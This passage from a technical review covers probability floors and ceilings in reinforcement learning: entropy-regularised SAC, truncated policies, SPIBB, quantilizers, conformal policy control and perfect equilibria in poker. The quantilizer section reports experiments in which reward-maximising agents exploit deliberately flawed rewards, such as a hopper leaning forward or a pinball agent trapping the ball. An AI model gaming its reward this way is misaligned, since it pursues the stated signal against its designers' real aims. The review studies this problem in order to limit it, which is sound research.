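Avoiding states with few good actions is a mistake if the agent must pass through one to succeed. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which every action is a number between −1 and 1. From the starting state, a negative action leads to state G and a positive one to state B. In G, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point, but any other action loses 20. In B, every action loses 1.

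An agent that only collects reward would go to G and act precisely. At a temperature of 1, however, G's lower entropy outweighs its higher reward. In G, the agent has to stay within a range of width 0.2, where its entropy is at most ln 0.2, or −1.6. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) In B, it can use the whole range of width 2, for an entropy of ln 2, or 0.7. With entropy included, G is worth about −0.6 and B about −0.3, so the agent prefers B, where it is certain to lose. SAC learned this wrong choice. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy method that doesn't include entropy in its value estimates, learned to choose G. The ranking of G and B reverses at a temperature just under 0.9.

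The same problem appeared in larger simulations. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which require precise actions at critical moments. It did better on three other tasks, including the hopper. Zhang and colleagues then removed the entropy part of SAC's estimates wherever it changed them a lot, and this mostly corrected SAC's mistakes on the vehicle and the quadrotor.

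A temperature that gives a useful margin around a cliff could therefore keep the agent from ever crossing a narrow bridge. A single temperature for the whole environment applies to both, so the designer has to know whether the agent ever needs to enter a tightly constrained state.

### Floors repel the agent too

A fence is a ceiling of zero, but a floor can also limit entropy. Put a floor L on one of n actions. If L is above the equal share 1/n, the entropy is highest when that action has a probability of exactly L and the others split the rest equally:

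$$H_{\max} = -L \ln L - (1-L)\ln\frac{1-L}{n-1}$$

With four actions and a floor of 0.5 on one of them, the maximum entropy is 1.24 instead of 1.39. The floor would have to be about 0.61 to limit entropy as much as the fence does. A floor of 0.25 or less does not lower the maximum, even if all four actions have one, because a policy that takes all four equally often already meets it.

An agent that also collects reward doesn't take all actions equally often, so a small floor can still force it to change its behaviour. If it would take the action with probability q without the floor, and q is below L, the floor lowers the state's value by

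$$\alpha\left[L \ln\frac{L}{q} + (1-L)\ln\frac{1-L}{1-q}\right]$$

If q is already above L, the floor has no effect. The formula also applies to the fence, where the forced probability is zero and the loss reduces to −α ln(1 − q). The learned bonus from the previous section is the rate at which this loss grows as the floor rises.

The next table uses the same four actions as before. One is worth 1 point less than the other three, and this worse action has either a fence or a floor on it.

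| Temperature | Loss from a fence | Loss from a floor of 0.2 | Loss from a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 2.06 | 0 | 1.41 |

At low temperatures, the fence has no effect because the agent wouldn't take the worse action anyway, but both floors force it to lose reward. At a temperature of 4, the agent already takes the worse action more than 20% of the time, so the smaller floor has no effect. The larger floor repels the agent at every temperature, because of lost reward at low temperatures and mainly because of lost entropy at high ones.

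Raising the temperature to keep a robot away from a ledge may therefore also drive it away from a junction where a large probability floor makes it visit an inspection bay. The floor would still hold at the junction, but the robot would pass through less often, so the inspectors would see it less often. A floor below the equal share avoids this side effect.

Using the mode after training causes another problem for floors. It reduces a small probability of a critical action to zero, as intended, but it also means the robot never enters the bay, which it was supposed to do on 20% of visits. The robot would always take an action with a floor of 60%. If a policy has floors, the designer has to keep its randomness and remove the critical actions some other way.

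### Continuous actions and truncated policies

For continuous actions, the maximum entropy depends on the width of the permitted range rather than the number of permitted actions. A policy confined to a range of width w has an entropy of at most ln w, so narrowing the steering range from 2 degrees to 0.2 lowers the maximum by 2.3. An agent rewarded for entropy should therefore avoid places where it has little room to steer.

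This works only if the learner calculates the entropy correctly. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, notes that for modern policies the designer has to ask whether the entropy can be computed at all, as well as whether to reward it. Constraints can raise this difficulty even for a simple bell curve. Stolz and colleagues study policies that start from a normal distribution and truncate it to the permitted set. They set the density outside the set to zero and divide the density inside by Z, the probability that the original distribution gave to the set:

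$$\pi^{s}(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{Z(s)} \quad \text{for permitted } a, \qquad Z(s) = \int_{\text{permitted}} \pi(a|s)\,da$$

Z is hard to calculate when the set has a complicated shape. Earlier work, including some by the same group, therefore drew actions from the truncated distribution but used the untruncated one to calculate probabilities and entropy.

This misleads the learner. Suppose the original distribution of steering angles has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 degree, and only angles between 1 and 2 degrees are allowed. Z is then 0.136. The untruncated entropy is 1.42, while the entropy of the angles the car uses is −0.08. The maximum for a range of width 1 is 0, so the car can hardly vary its steering more than it already does. But increasing the standard deviation to 10 degrees raises the untruncated entropy by 2.3. The learner gets a large reward for barely changing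 the car's behaviour, and it can get more by widening the distribution further. The untruncated entropy also doesn't depend on the width of the permitted range, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid tight places.

*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) reports a similar runaway in policies that use the tanh function to squash a normal distribution into the permitted range. On four tasks, the actions drifted towards the limits, the learned standard deviation exploded, and training collapsed. Truncated policies were stable on the same tasks.

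Using the untruncated log-probability can also move the policy's mean in the wrong direction. In the steering example, the average permitted angle is 1.38 degrees. If 1.2 degrees does better than expected, the learner should favour smaller angles by lowering the mean of the original distribution. The correct gradient is proportional to 1.2 − 1.38 and lowers the mean, but the untruncated gradient is proportional to 1.2 − 0 and raises it. For an on-policy method with perfect estimates, these errors would cancel over many samples, because the term the learner leaves out is the same for every action in a state. With small batches and rough estimates they don't fully cancel, and in SAC the log-probability is also part of the objective.

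Stolz and colleagues correct both quantities by estimating Z. If the permitted set is a box, with a separate range for each component of the action, exact formulas exist. For other convex shapes, they calculate the values for the largest box that fits inside the set and for the smallest box that contains it. The true values of Z and of the entropy lie between the two, so they take a weighted average:

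$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{d}}\right)\times\text{inner value} \;+\; \frac{1}{2^{d}}\times\text{outer value}$$

Here d is the number of components. The outer box's weight falls from 1/4 in two dimensions to 1/64 in six, because much more of the box lies outside the set in higher dimensions. On 6,000 randomly generated cases with two to six dimensions, this average had the lowest median error in Z for each number of dimensions.

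They then trained SAC and PPO, with ten runs per method, on three tasks where the permitted sets guaranteed safety. Two of the tasks were to reach a goal among obstacles, one in two dimensions and the other in three. With the untruncated values, both algorithms struggled or failed to learn these two tasks. With the corrected values, both learned the two-dimensional task well and did less well in three dimensions, where SAC with the outer box achieved the highest returns.

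The third task was to stabilise a quadrotor. The exact box formulas gave the best results with PPO and tied with the inner box for the best results with SAC, while training with untruncated values on the same boxes failed. When PPO used the more complicated sets, however, the untruncated values did slightly better than the estimates. The gain therefore seems most reliable when the values are exact. Boxes also take the least computing time, since the exact formulas add very little.

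The outer box often led to the highest returns, even though it had the largest errors in Z above two dimensions. Stolz and colleagues attribute this to very small permitted sets, where Z is close to zero and its logarithm becomes unstable. The outer box overestimates Z, which keeps the estimate further from zero.

The method extends to permitted sets with gaps, such as the two ways round an obstacle. The learner covers the set with several boxes and treats the policy as a mixture, in which box i has weight wᵢ, its share of the permitted probability. If Hᵢ is the entropy within box i, the total entropy is

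$$H = -\sum_i w_i \ln w_i + \sum_i w_i H_i$$

The paper's formula leaves out the weights in the second sum. For two equally likely ranges of width 2 with uniform steering in each, it would give an entropy of 2.08 instead of the correct 1.39, so the agent would get too much reward for having two ways round. Stolz and colleagues have not yet tested these mixtures in training.

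## Ceilings taken from a trusted policy

A designer has to know something about a danger, such as a cliff, to fence it off or set a penalty for falling. When nobody has that knowledge but an older policy has done the same job for years without serious harm, the designer can take the bounds from that policy. The new agent may then take doubtful actions no more often than the old policy did, or up to a fixed multiple of that rate.

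Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) applies ceilings from a trusted policy to actions whose consequences the agent has seen too rarely to judge, while the quantilizer applies them to every action because its designer doubts the reward.

### Where the records run out

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, study offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try actions before deployment. They call the policy that produced the records the baseline. An agent that estimates rewards and transition probabilities from the records, then finds the best policy for those estimates, goes wrong on rarely recorded actions. If an action led straight to the goal on its only recorded try, its estimated success rate is 100%, and an agent that always picks the highest estimate will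 choose it.

SPIBB counts how often each pair of state and action appears in the records and compares the count with a threshold N∧, for example 10. The agent chooses freely among actions with enough records. For the scarce ones, there are two possible rules, where π_b is the baseline:

$$\text{Copying rule: } \pi(a|s) = \pi_b(a|s) \qquad\qquad \text{Ceiling rule: } \pi(a|s) \le \pi_b(a|s)$$

The copying rule amounts to a floor and a ceiling at the same value. The baseline satisfies both rules, so the bounds cannot conflict.

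Suppose the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The third action is scarce, and the first has the highest estimated value. The copying rule keeps 0.2 on the third action and moves the rest to the first, giving 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The ceiling rule lets the agent drop the third action, giving 1, 0 and 0. If the third action had the highest estimated value and the first had the second highest, both rules would give 0.8, 0 and 0.2.

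An example from Laroche and colleagues has a scarce action that looks bad and another that looks good.

| Action | Estimated value | Records | Baseline | Copying rule | Ceiling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Too few | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | Too few | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If every action in a state is scarce, both rules reproduce the baseline exactly. The ceilings then add up to 1, so the agent has to give each action the full probability its ceiling allows.

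The agent also takes the bounds into account when it plans. Under the copying rule, it has to copy the scarce actions, so it will tend to avoid states where those actions look bad.

### What the guarantee is worth

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the copying rule produces a policy that falls short of the baseline by at most

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated improvement}$$

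Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible return. The estimated improvement is how much the new policy appears to outperform the baseline, based on the records.

The proof groups actions into blocks, each starting with a well-recorded action and continuing with the baseline's choices among scarce actions until the next well-recorded one. Because the baseline collected the data, the data already contain at least N∧ examples of how each block turns out, so the agent never needs a separate estimate for a scarce action. The ceiling rule has no such guarantee, because it lets the agent drop a scarce action from a block, and the data don't cover what would happen then.

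The formula gives very weak protection at realistic thresholds. For a grid with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest return of 1, a threshold of 10 records makes the first term about 181 at 95% confidence, although every policy scores between 0 and 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million records. The practical case for SPIBB therefore depends on experiments.

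### Results on a grid and a helicopter

The main experiment uses a five-by-five grid of this kind, where the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves as intended 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 journeys, trained a policy on each with several methods, and repeated this 100,000 times.

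The agent that trusted its estimates beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often learned a disastrous policy. This happened even with some very large datasets, because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that they appear only once or twice. Under the ceiling rule, even the worst 1% of runs scored above the baseline on average. The copying rule did slightly worse, and its worst runs fell below the baseline only with a low threshold and ten journeys.

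A competing method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent takes a scarce action. It matched the ceiling rule on average when the penalty's weight was 0.003, though some runs on small datasets still performed badly. At 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect, and at 0.004 the agent stayed away from the goal. A ceiling avoids this tuning problem because it works the same way whatever the size of the rewards.

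The rule without a guarantee probably did better because a decent baseline seldom takes bad actions. An action that is rare in the data is therefore usually a poor one, and dropping it on limited evidence does little harm. When the data came from random moves instead, rarity no longer indicated a poor action, and the copying rule did slightly better.

Laroche and colleagues also trained a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts. No state appears twice in this task, so they counted similar states as partial records. Ordinary Q-learning with a neural network did worse than the baseline on average. The copying rule improved average performance at any threshold of 1 or more, and performance in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

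### Softer limits and the wider field

With a threshold of 10, the ninth record of an action changes nothing and the tenth frees the agent completely. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces this jump with a budget for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\bigl|\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)\bigr| \le \epsilon$$

The factor e(s,a) measures how uncertain the estimate for an action is, and it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. Suppose the first two actions in the three-action example have 100 records each and the third has 4, so the factors are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Moving 0.1 of probability from the second action to the first then uses 0.02 of the budget, and moving it from the third to the first uses 0.06. In tests with SPIBB's threshold at 10, the softer version was safer than SPIBB and performed better on average.

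Most offline learning now uses neural networks and continuous actions, where counting is difficult. In *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the baseline's density directly by fitting a generative model to the records. The agent may then take any action the baseline was reasonably likely to take, even if it isn't in the records. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods that keep the agent close to the recorded actions are too cautious and can miss the best policy.

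By 2025, several methods could adjust the strength of a constraint during training, but each did so within one family of constraints. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, connect three families. A support constraint forbids only the actions the baseline never takes. A density constraint penalises departures from its probabilities. Weighted behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on some than on others. In their framework, the best policy has the form

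$$\pi(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_b(a|s)^{\lambda/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where α is the temperature and λ sets the type of constraint. At λ = 0 the baseline matters only through the actions it rules out. At λ = α this is the formula for a teacher policy from the cliff experiment. Much larger values give imitation. The table applies the formula to the same baseline of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with α = 1 and a third action worth 1 point more than the others.

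| λ | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (support) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 1 (density) | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 (towards imitation) | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

At λ = 5 the policy takes the first action much more often than the baseline does. A large λ concentrates the policy on the baseline's most common action rather than copying the baseline's probabilities, so a rare action can become even rarer.

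The algorithm learns λ much as DualCRL learns its bonuses. It raises λ when the policy's actions are, on average, too improbable under the baseline, and lowers it when they are more probable than the constraint requires. Han and colleagues report the best overall results on D4RL and NeoRL2, two standard collections of offline tasks. However, their constraint applies to the average over all recorded states, because a separate one for each state would be impractical. The policy can therefore differ greatly from the baseline in a few states if it stays close elsewhere. SPIBB doesn't allow this where records are scarce.

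### Ceilings against a flawed reward

More data makes SPIBB's ceilings unnecessary, but it doesn't help if the reward leaves out something important. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for this problem while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of her work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

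A quantilizer starts from a base policy, such as a model of what people would do. It ranks the actions by expected reward and draws at random from the top share q of the base policy's probability. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this out as probabilities. If D(a) is the base policy's probability for an action, the quantilizer takes each action above the cut-off with probability D(a)/q, gives the remainder to the action at the cut-off, and never takes the others. This is the result of the filling rule with no floors and the ceiling

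$$\pi(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

The baseline in the earlier example gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the third action is best and the first is second best, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 has a ceiling of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 on the third action, so it takes that action 80% of the time and the first action 20%. SPIBB's ceiling on scarce actions is the case q = 1, where the ceiling equals the baseline probability.

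The ceiling protects against costs that nobody has specified. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the ceiling by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

so the expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. The proof needs no information about which actions are costly, but it does need c(a) to be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

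The quantilizer also has the highest expected reward of any policy with this guarantee. If a policy satisfies the inequality for every non-negative cost, it must satisfy it for a cost of 1 on one action and 0 on all others. For that cost, the inequality is the ceiling on that action's probability. The same holds for each action, so the guarantee and the set of ceilings are equivalent. The filling rule gives the best policy under those ceilings, which is the quantilizer.

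If the base policy causes a disaster 1 time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most 1 time in 1,000. It reaches that limit when all the disastrous actions are among the top 10%. An agent that maximised the stated reward would cause a disaster every time if the action with the highest reward were disastrous. A smaller q selects actions with higher stated reward but raises the limit on disasters, which reaches 100% at q = 0.0001.

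### Ceilings at every step

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If the agent quantilizes at each of T steps, the factors multiply, so the probability of a particular sequence of actions can rise by a factor of (1/q)^T.

| Steps | Largest increase at q = 0.1 | Limit on a base risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 times | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 10% |
| 4 | 10,000 times | 100% |

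The case in the last row can happen. Suppose a disaster requires four unusual actions in a row, and the base policy takes each of them 10% of the time, so its risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000. If each of the four actions has the highest stated reward at its step, the quantilizer takes all of them with certainty.

Risk doesn't compound like this if one bad action is enough for a disaster and earlier choices don't affect later risks. The base policy's total risk and the quantilizer's limit then both grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so their ratio stays at about 10. The danger comes from plans whose individual steps look ordinary but whose combination is rare.

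The agent could instead quantilize once, over whole plans, which keeps the total factor at 1/q. If a total factor of 10 is spread evenly over four steps, each action can have at most 1.78 times its base probability. Over 100 steps the limit falls to 1.02 times, so the agent can hardly do more than imitate the base policy. The ceiling could also apply to visitation densities, so that the agent's share of time in any state is at most 1/q times the base policy's. The proof for a single choice then also covers any cost that depends on the state, however long the task. Unlike the visit quotas discussed earlier, these ceilings can always be met, because the base policy already meets them.

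### When the left-out part is a benefit

The guarantee may fail if the reward also leaves out benefits. Suppose nine in ten of the base policy's actions bring an unstated benefit of 1, and the remaining tenth do an unstated harm of 9. These cancel out on average, so the base policy looks harmless. If the harmful actions also have the highest stated reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes only those and does 9 units of unstated harm each time.

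Carey finds that the quantilizer has the best worst case if the unstated effects have a known upper limit. If they have only a lower limit, either imitating the base policy or maximising the stated reward gives a better guarantee than the quantilizer. If they have no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee.

He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. A one-legged hopper earned reward for leaning forward instead of for travelling, a car earned reward for being far to the right instead of for reaching its goal, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human recordings with the highest stated reward.

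In all three tasks, agents that maximised the stated reward exploited its flaws and did badly on the real aim, while the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopper task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, even though the theory gave a guarantee for one of them, pinball. A shortage of data may be one reason, since 1% of the 3,835 hopper recordings is about 38, while 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about 4.

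In a 2026 discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one contributor described training a quantilizer as an open problem. A designer who can sample from the base policy can approximate one without training. If the agent draws ten candidate actions from it and takes the best, its chance of taking any given action is at most ten times the base probability, the same ceiling as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. On average, the chosen action is at about the 91st percentile of the base policy's actions, compared with the 95th for a true quantilizer.

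### A poor or narrow baseline

An agent that takes its ceilings from a baseline policy also takes on some of that policy's behaviour. Laroche and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems with 50 states. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the best policy, both SPIBB rules were too cautious on small datasets. The agent that relied on its estimates was safer and did better on average, though SPIBB caught up as the data grew. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way to the best policy, the result reversed, and only the SPIBB rules were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

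The ceiling also limits better actions that the base policy rarely takes. If the base policy takes such an action once in 1,000 choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most 1% of the time. To take it every time, the agent needs q = 0.001, which allows the expected harm from any unstated side effect to rise to as much as 1,000 times its level under the base policy. The ceiling is equally low whether an action is rare because it is dangerous or because nobody thought of it.

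Under SPIBB, more records of the action can lift the constraint on it, but they accumulate slowly. If the baseline takes the action on 1% of visits to a state, ten records require about 1,000 visits. Under the ceiling rule, the agent may drop the action if the first few tries go badly, and further deployments then produce no new records to correct the estimate. Laroche and colleagues suggest that the copying rule may be preferable when the agent learns in several rounds, because the agent keeps trying actions with few records.

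If the base policy always takes the same action, every other action has a ceiling of zero, whatever the value of q. A very accurate model of a person could come close to this if it predicts their next action with near certainty. A designer could widen the base policy by varying what the modelled person thinks of first. But a wider policy also includes more actions that are foolish, and the quantilizer only guarantees that expected harm stays within a multiple of the base policy's.

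The argument for these methods is that their rigidity makes them safe. Carey presents Taylor's proof that if a policy has any chance of taking an action the base policy never takes, there is no limit on how badly it can do. The action could do arbitrarily large harm that never appears in the base policy's record. Laroche and colleagues point out that poor baselines are easy to improve on safely anyway. SPIBB is most useful where the existing policy is good and a bad update would do serious damage, which is also where people are most likely to trust that policy.

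Taylor also suggests limiting the ceilings to one domain, so that a quantilizer has low impact there but can be more ambitious elsewhere. MIRI also defends the approach against the worry that an agent aiming for "good enough" might build a maximiser to do its work. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the base policy hardly ever would. If the base policy's probability of doing so is one in a million and q = 0.1, the quantilizer's probability is at most one in 100,000.

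### Choosing the ceiling from data

Taylor's theory does not fix the value of q. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a safe policy and an optimised but untested one. The user states an acceptable level of risk, and they use it to calculate a limit, β, on departure from the safe policy. Wherever the optimised policy's probability for an action exceeds β times the safe policy's, they reduce it to that level, and then they rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. A β near zero gives back the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the optimised policy unchanged.

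To choose β, the method estimates the risk at each value by reweighting the safe policy's past outcomes, so an action that the new policy would take three times as often counts three times as much. It then searches upwards from the safest value and stops before the first one whose estimated risk, with an allowance for a worst-case next outcome, exceeds the user's limit. This keeps the expected risk within the limit, even with finite data. Picking the largest β that looks safe would favour values whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

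Setting the ceiling from records of harm can be much less restrictive than using a quantilizer. If the safe policy fails 1% of the time and the user accepts 5%, Taylor's argument allows each probability to rise at most fivefold, because all the extra probability might go to harmful actions. If the records show that most of it goes to harmless actions, a much higher ceiling is acceptable. However, this method requires measuring the harm, whereas a quantilizer also limits harms that nobody has thought to record.

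Prinster and colleagues tested their approach on medical question answering, on choosing which data to collect, and on designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved results, because the agent wasted fewer evaluations on designs that could not work.

A limit on expected risk still allows some bad deployments. If nine deployed policies fail 1% of the time and a tenth fails 41% of the time, the average is 5%. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, therefore limit the chance that any selected policy exceeds the acceptable risk. They estimate how far the risk estimates could fall below the true risks across all candidate policies at once, and add that margin to each estimate before comparing it with the acceptable risk. Unlike the earlier guarantee, which holds for finite data, theirs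 holds only as the amount of data grows without bound.

A designer can repeat such a procedure, using each checked policy as the reference for the next. An action's probability could then rise tenfold per round, from 0.1% to 100% in three rounds, with the harm checked again each time. This is the same thousandfold increase that makes q = 0.001 so risky, but the agent gathers evidence along the way. If the first policy never takes an action, its probability stays at zero in every round.

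## Minimum probabilities in algorithms for poker

Upper bounds on action probabilities, taken from an older policy, keep an agent out of situations that the older policy never entered. In poker, however, an opponent's unusual bet can lead to a situation that neither player planned for. Game theorists prepare for this by giving every action of both players a small minimum probability, so that every situation occurs occasionally.

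Poker programs usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Two-player poker is zero-sum, meaning one player wins what the other loses, so an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. Libratus, a program built on this idea, beat a team of top professionals in January 2017. But Kroer, Farina and Sandholm explain in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) that an equilibrium policy guarantees no more than this value. If the opponent makes a big mistake, a player who follows the equilibrium may later lose everything gained from it.

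### A game with two decisions

Kroer and colleagues illustrate this with a very small zero-sum game. The following game works the same way. Player 1 chooses whether to leave or stay. If player 1 stays, player 2 can collect 5 points from player 1 or waive them.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's result | Player 2's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | (no decision) | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | Collect | −5 | 5 |
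| Stay | Waive | 0 | 0 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for player 1 to leave and for player 2 to plan to waive if player 1 stays. Given that plan, player 1 gets 0 whether they leave or stay, and player 2's choice doesn't affect the result because player 1 never stays. But if player 1 stays by mistake, player 2 gives up 5 points by waiving. The linear programme behind DualCRL similarly doesn't rule out bad actions in states the agent never visits.

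*Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Selten, 1975) closed the gap with perturbed games, in which players must take every action with at least some small probability. If that minimum is ε, player 1 stays with probability at least ε, so collecting earns player 2 at least 5ε more on average than waiving. However small ε is, player 2 should therefore collect as often as the minimum probability of waiving allows. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of the perturbed games' equilibria as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. It is also called a trembling-hand equilibrium because the forced actions resemble slips of the hand. In this game, the perfect equilibrium is "leave, and collect if player 1 stays".

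Selten's earlier remedy, subgame perfection, requires equilibrium play in every part of the game that could stand alone as a game. That is enough here, but not when players lack information. Suppose a dealer rolls a die under a cup before player 1 decides. If player 1 stays, player 2 guesses whether the die shows a six, and wins 6 points from player 1 if the guess is right. Saying "not six" earns 5 points on average, and saying "six" earns 1. Since player 2 can't see the die, the guess doesn't stand alone as a game, and subgame perfection permits player 2 to say "six". Requiring player 1 to stay with at least some minimum probability rules this out. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) uses a similar game about guessing an ace.

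### Planning for one's own slips

A player's own floors also affect that player's earlier choices, as in the cliff example. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an example in which only one player makes decisions. The player can go Out for 1 point, or go In and then choose G for 1 point or B for 0 points. Without floors, going In and choosing G is as good as going Out. But if p is the probability of going In and q the probability of then choosing B, the expected payoff is 1 − pq. Any floor on B therefore makes Out the better choice. This remains true as the floor shrinks, so the only perfect equilibrium is to go Out, and to choose G after going In by mistake.

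It is debatable whether a player should plan around slips that will hardly ever happen. In quasi-perfect equilibrium, an alternative to Selten's concept, a player considers only the opponent's future slips, so either first move is allowed in this game. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that Selten's version can select an inadmissible policy, meaning one that never does better than some other policy and sometimes does worse. For example, suppose Out gives a payoff of zero when a second player slips. Going In and choosing G is then at least as good as going Out in every case, yet under Selten's version a player who slips more often than the second player should still go Out.

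### Learning from regret

In *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (2017), Farina, Kroer and Sandholm adapted a learning method already standard for ordinary poker to solve perturbed versions of the game. A behaviourally constrained game has separate linear constraints on the action probabilities at each decision point, and minimum probabilities are a special case.

The method relies on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by using some fixed policy all along. If the player used policies x₁ to x_T against an opponent's y₁ to y_T, and u is the player's payoff, the average regret for not using policy x̂ is

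$$\bar R(\hat x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(\hat x, y_t) - u(x_t, y_t)\bigr]$$

If neither player's average regret exceeds 0.01 for any policy x̂, then when both play their average policies, neither can gain more than 0.02 by switching to another policy alone. A program can therefore approach an equilibrium by playing against itself and reducing both players' average regret.

Regret matching is a simple method that keeps a running total of regret for each action and chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probability proportional to those totals. A faster variant also resets negative totals to zero after every round.

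Poker has too many complete policies to track this way, so counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) runs regret matching separately at each information set. An information set is everything a player knows when making a decision, including their cards and the bets so far. CFR weights the regrets there by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to that point. If the opponent never plays into an information set, the weight is zero and the program learns nothing there.

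### Building the floors into the policy

Farina and colleagues enforce a floor p(a) on each action by writing the policy as

$$\pi(a) = p(a) + \tau f(a), \qquad \tau = 1 - \sum_b p(b)$$

where f is a free policy chosen by regret matching. Every choice of f satisfies the floors, and every permitted policy corresponds to exactly one f, provided the floors add up to less than 1. This is the forced move from the start of the report. The floors hold exactly from the first round, without a learned bonus.

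The regrets also have to change so that they compare the policy only with permitted alternatives. Each action's regret compares the policy with taking that action as often as the other actions' floors allow. In the next table, each of three actions has a floor of 0.05, so τ is 0.85 and no action can have a probability above 0.9.

| Action | Regret total | Free policy | Actual probability | Value this round | Value if taken 90% of the time | Change in regret |
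|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 3 | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 2 | 1.80 | +0.21 |
| Call | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2625 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.64 |
| Fold | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.75 | −2.34 |

The policy earns about 1.59 on average. Always raising would earn 2, but the minimum probabilities make that impossible, so the regret for raising grows by 0.21 rather than 0.41. After this update, the program raises 81% of the time, calls 14% and folds 5%.

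Farina and colleagues prove that a player's average regret in the perturbed game after T rounds is at most

$$\gamma\,|\mathcal I|\,\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{T}}$$

Here γ is the range of possible payoffs, |I| is the number of the player's information sets and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. The original CFR has the same bound, so the floors don't weaken the guarantee. But the bound is loose. With 100 information sets, three actions and a payoff range of 20, it is still about 3.5 after a million rounds.

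Ceilings are harder to handle this way. For general constraints, |A| becomes the number of corners of the permitted set, and the program must track a regret for each corner. With ten actions, a floor on each leaves ten corners, but a ceiling of 0.2 on each creates 252, one for each set of five actions given probability 0.2.

### Results on Leduc poker

Farina and colleagues tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game used as a benchmark. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card, and a second round follows. A player who pairs the shared card wins; otherwise the higher card wins. They used two versions of the game, one with three pairs of cards and one with five. Every action in a run had the same minimum probability, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 across runs.

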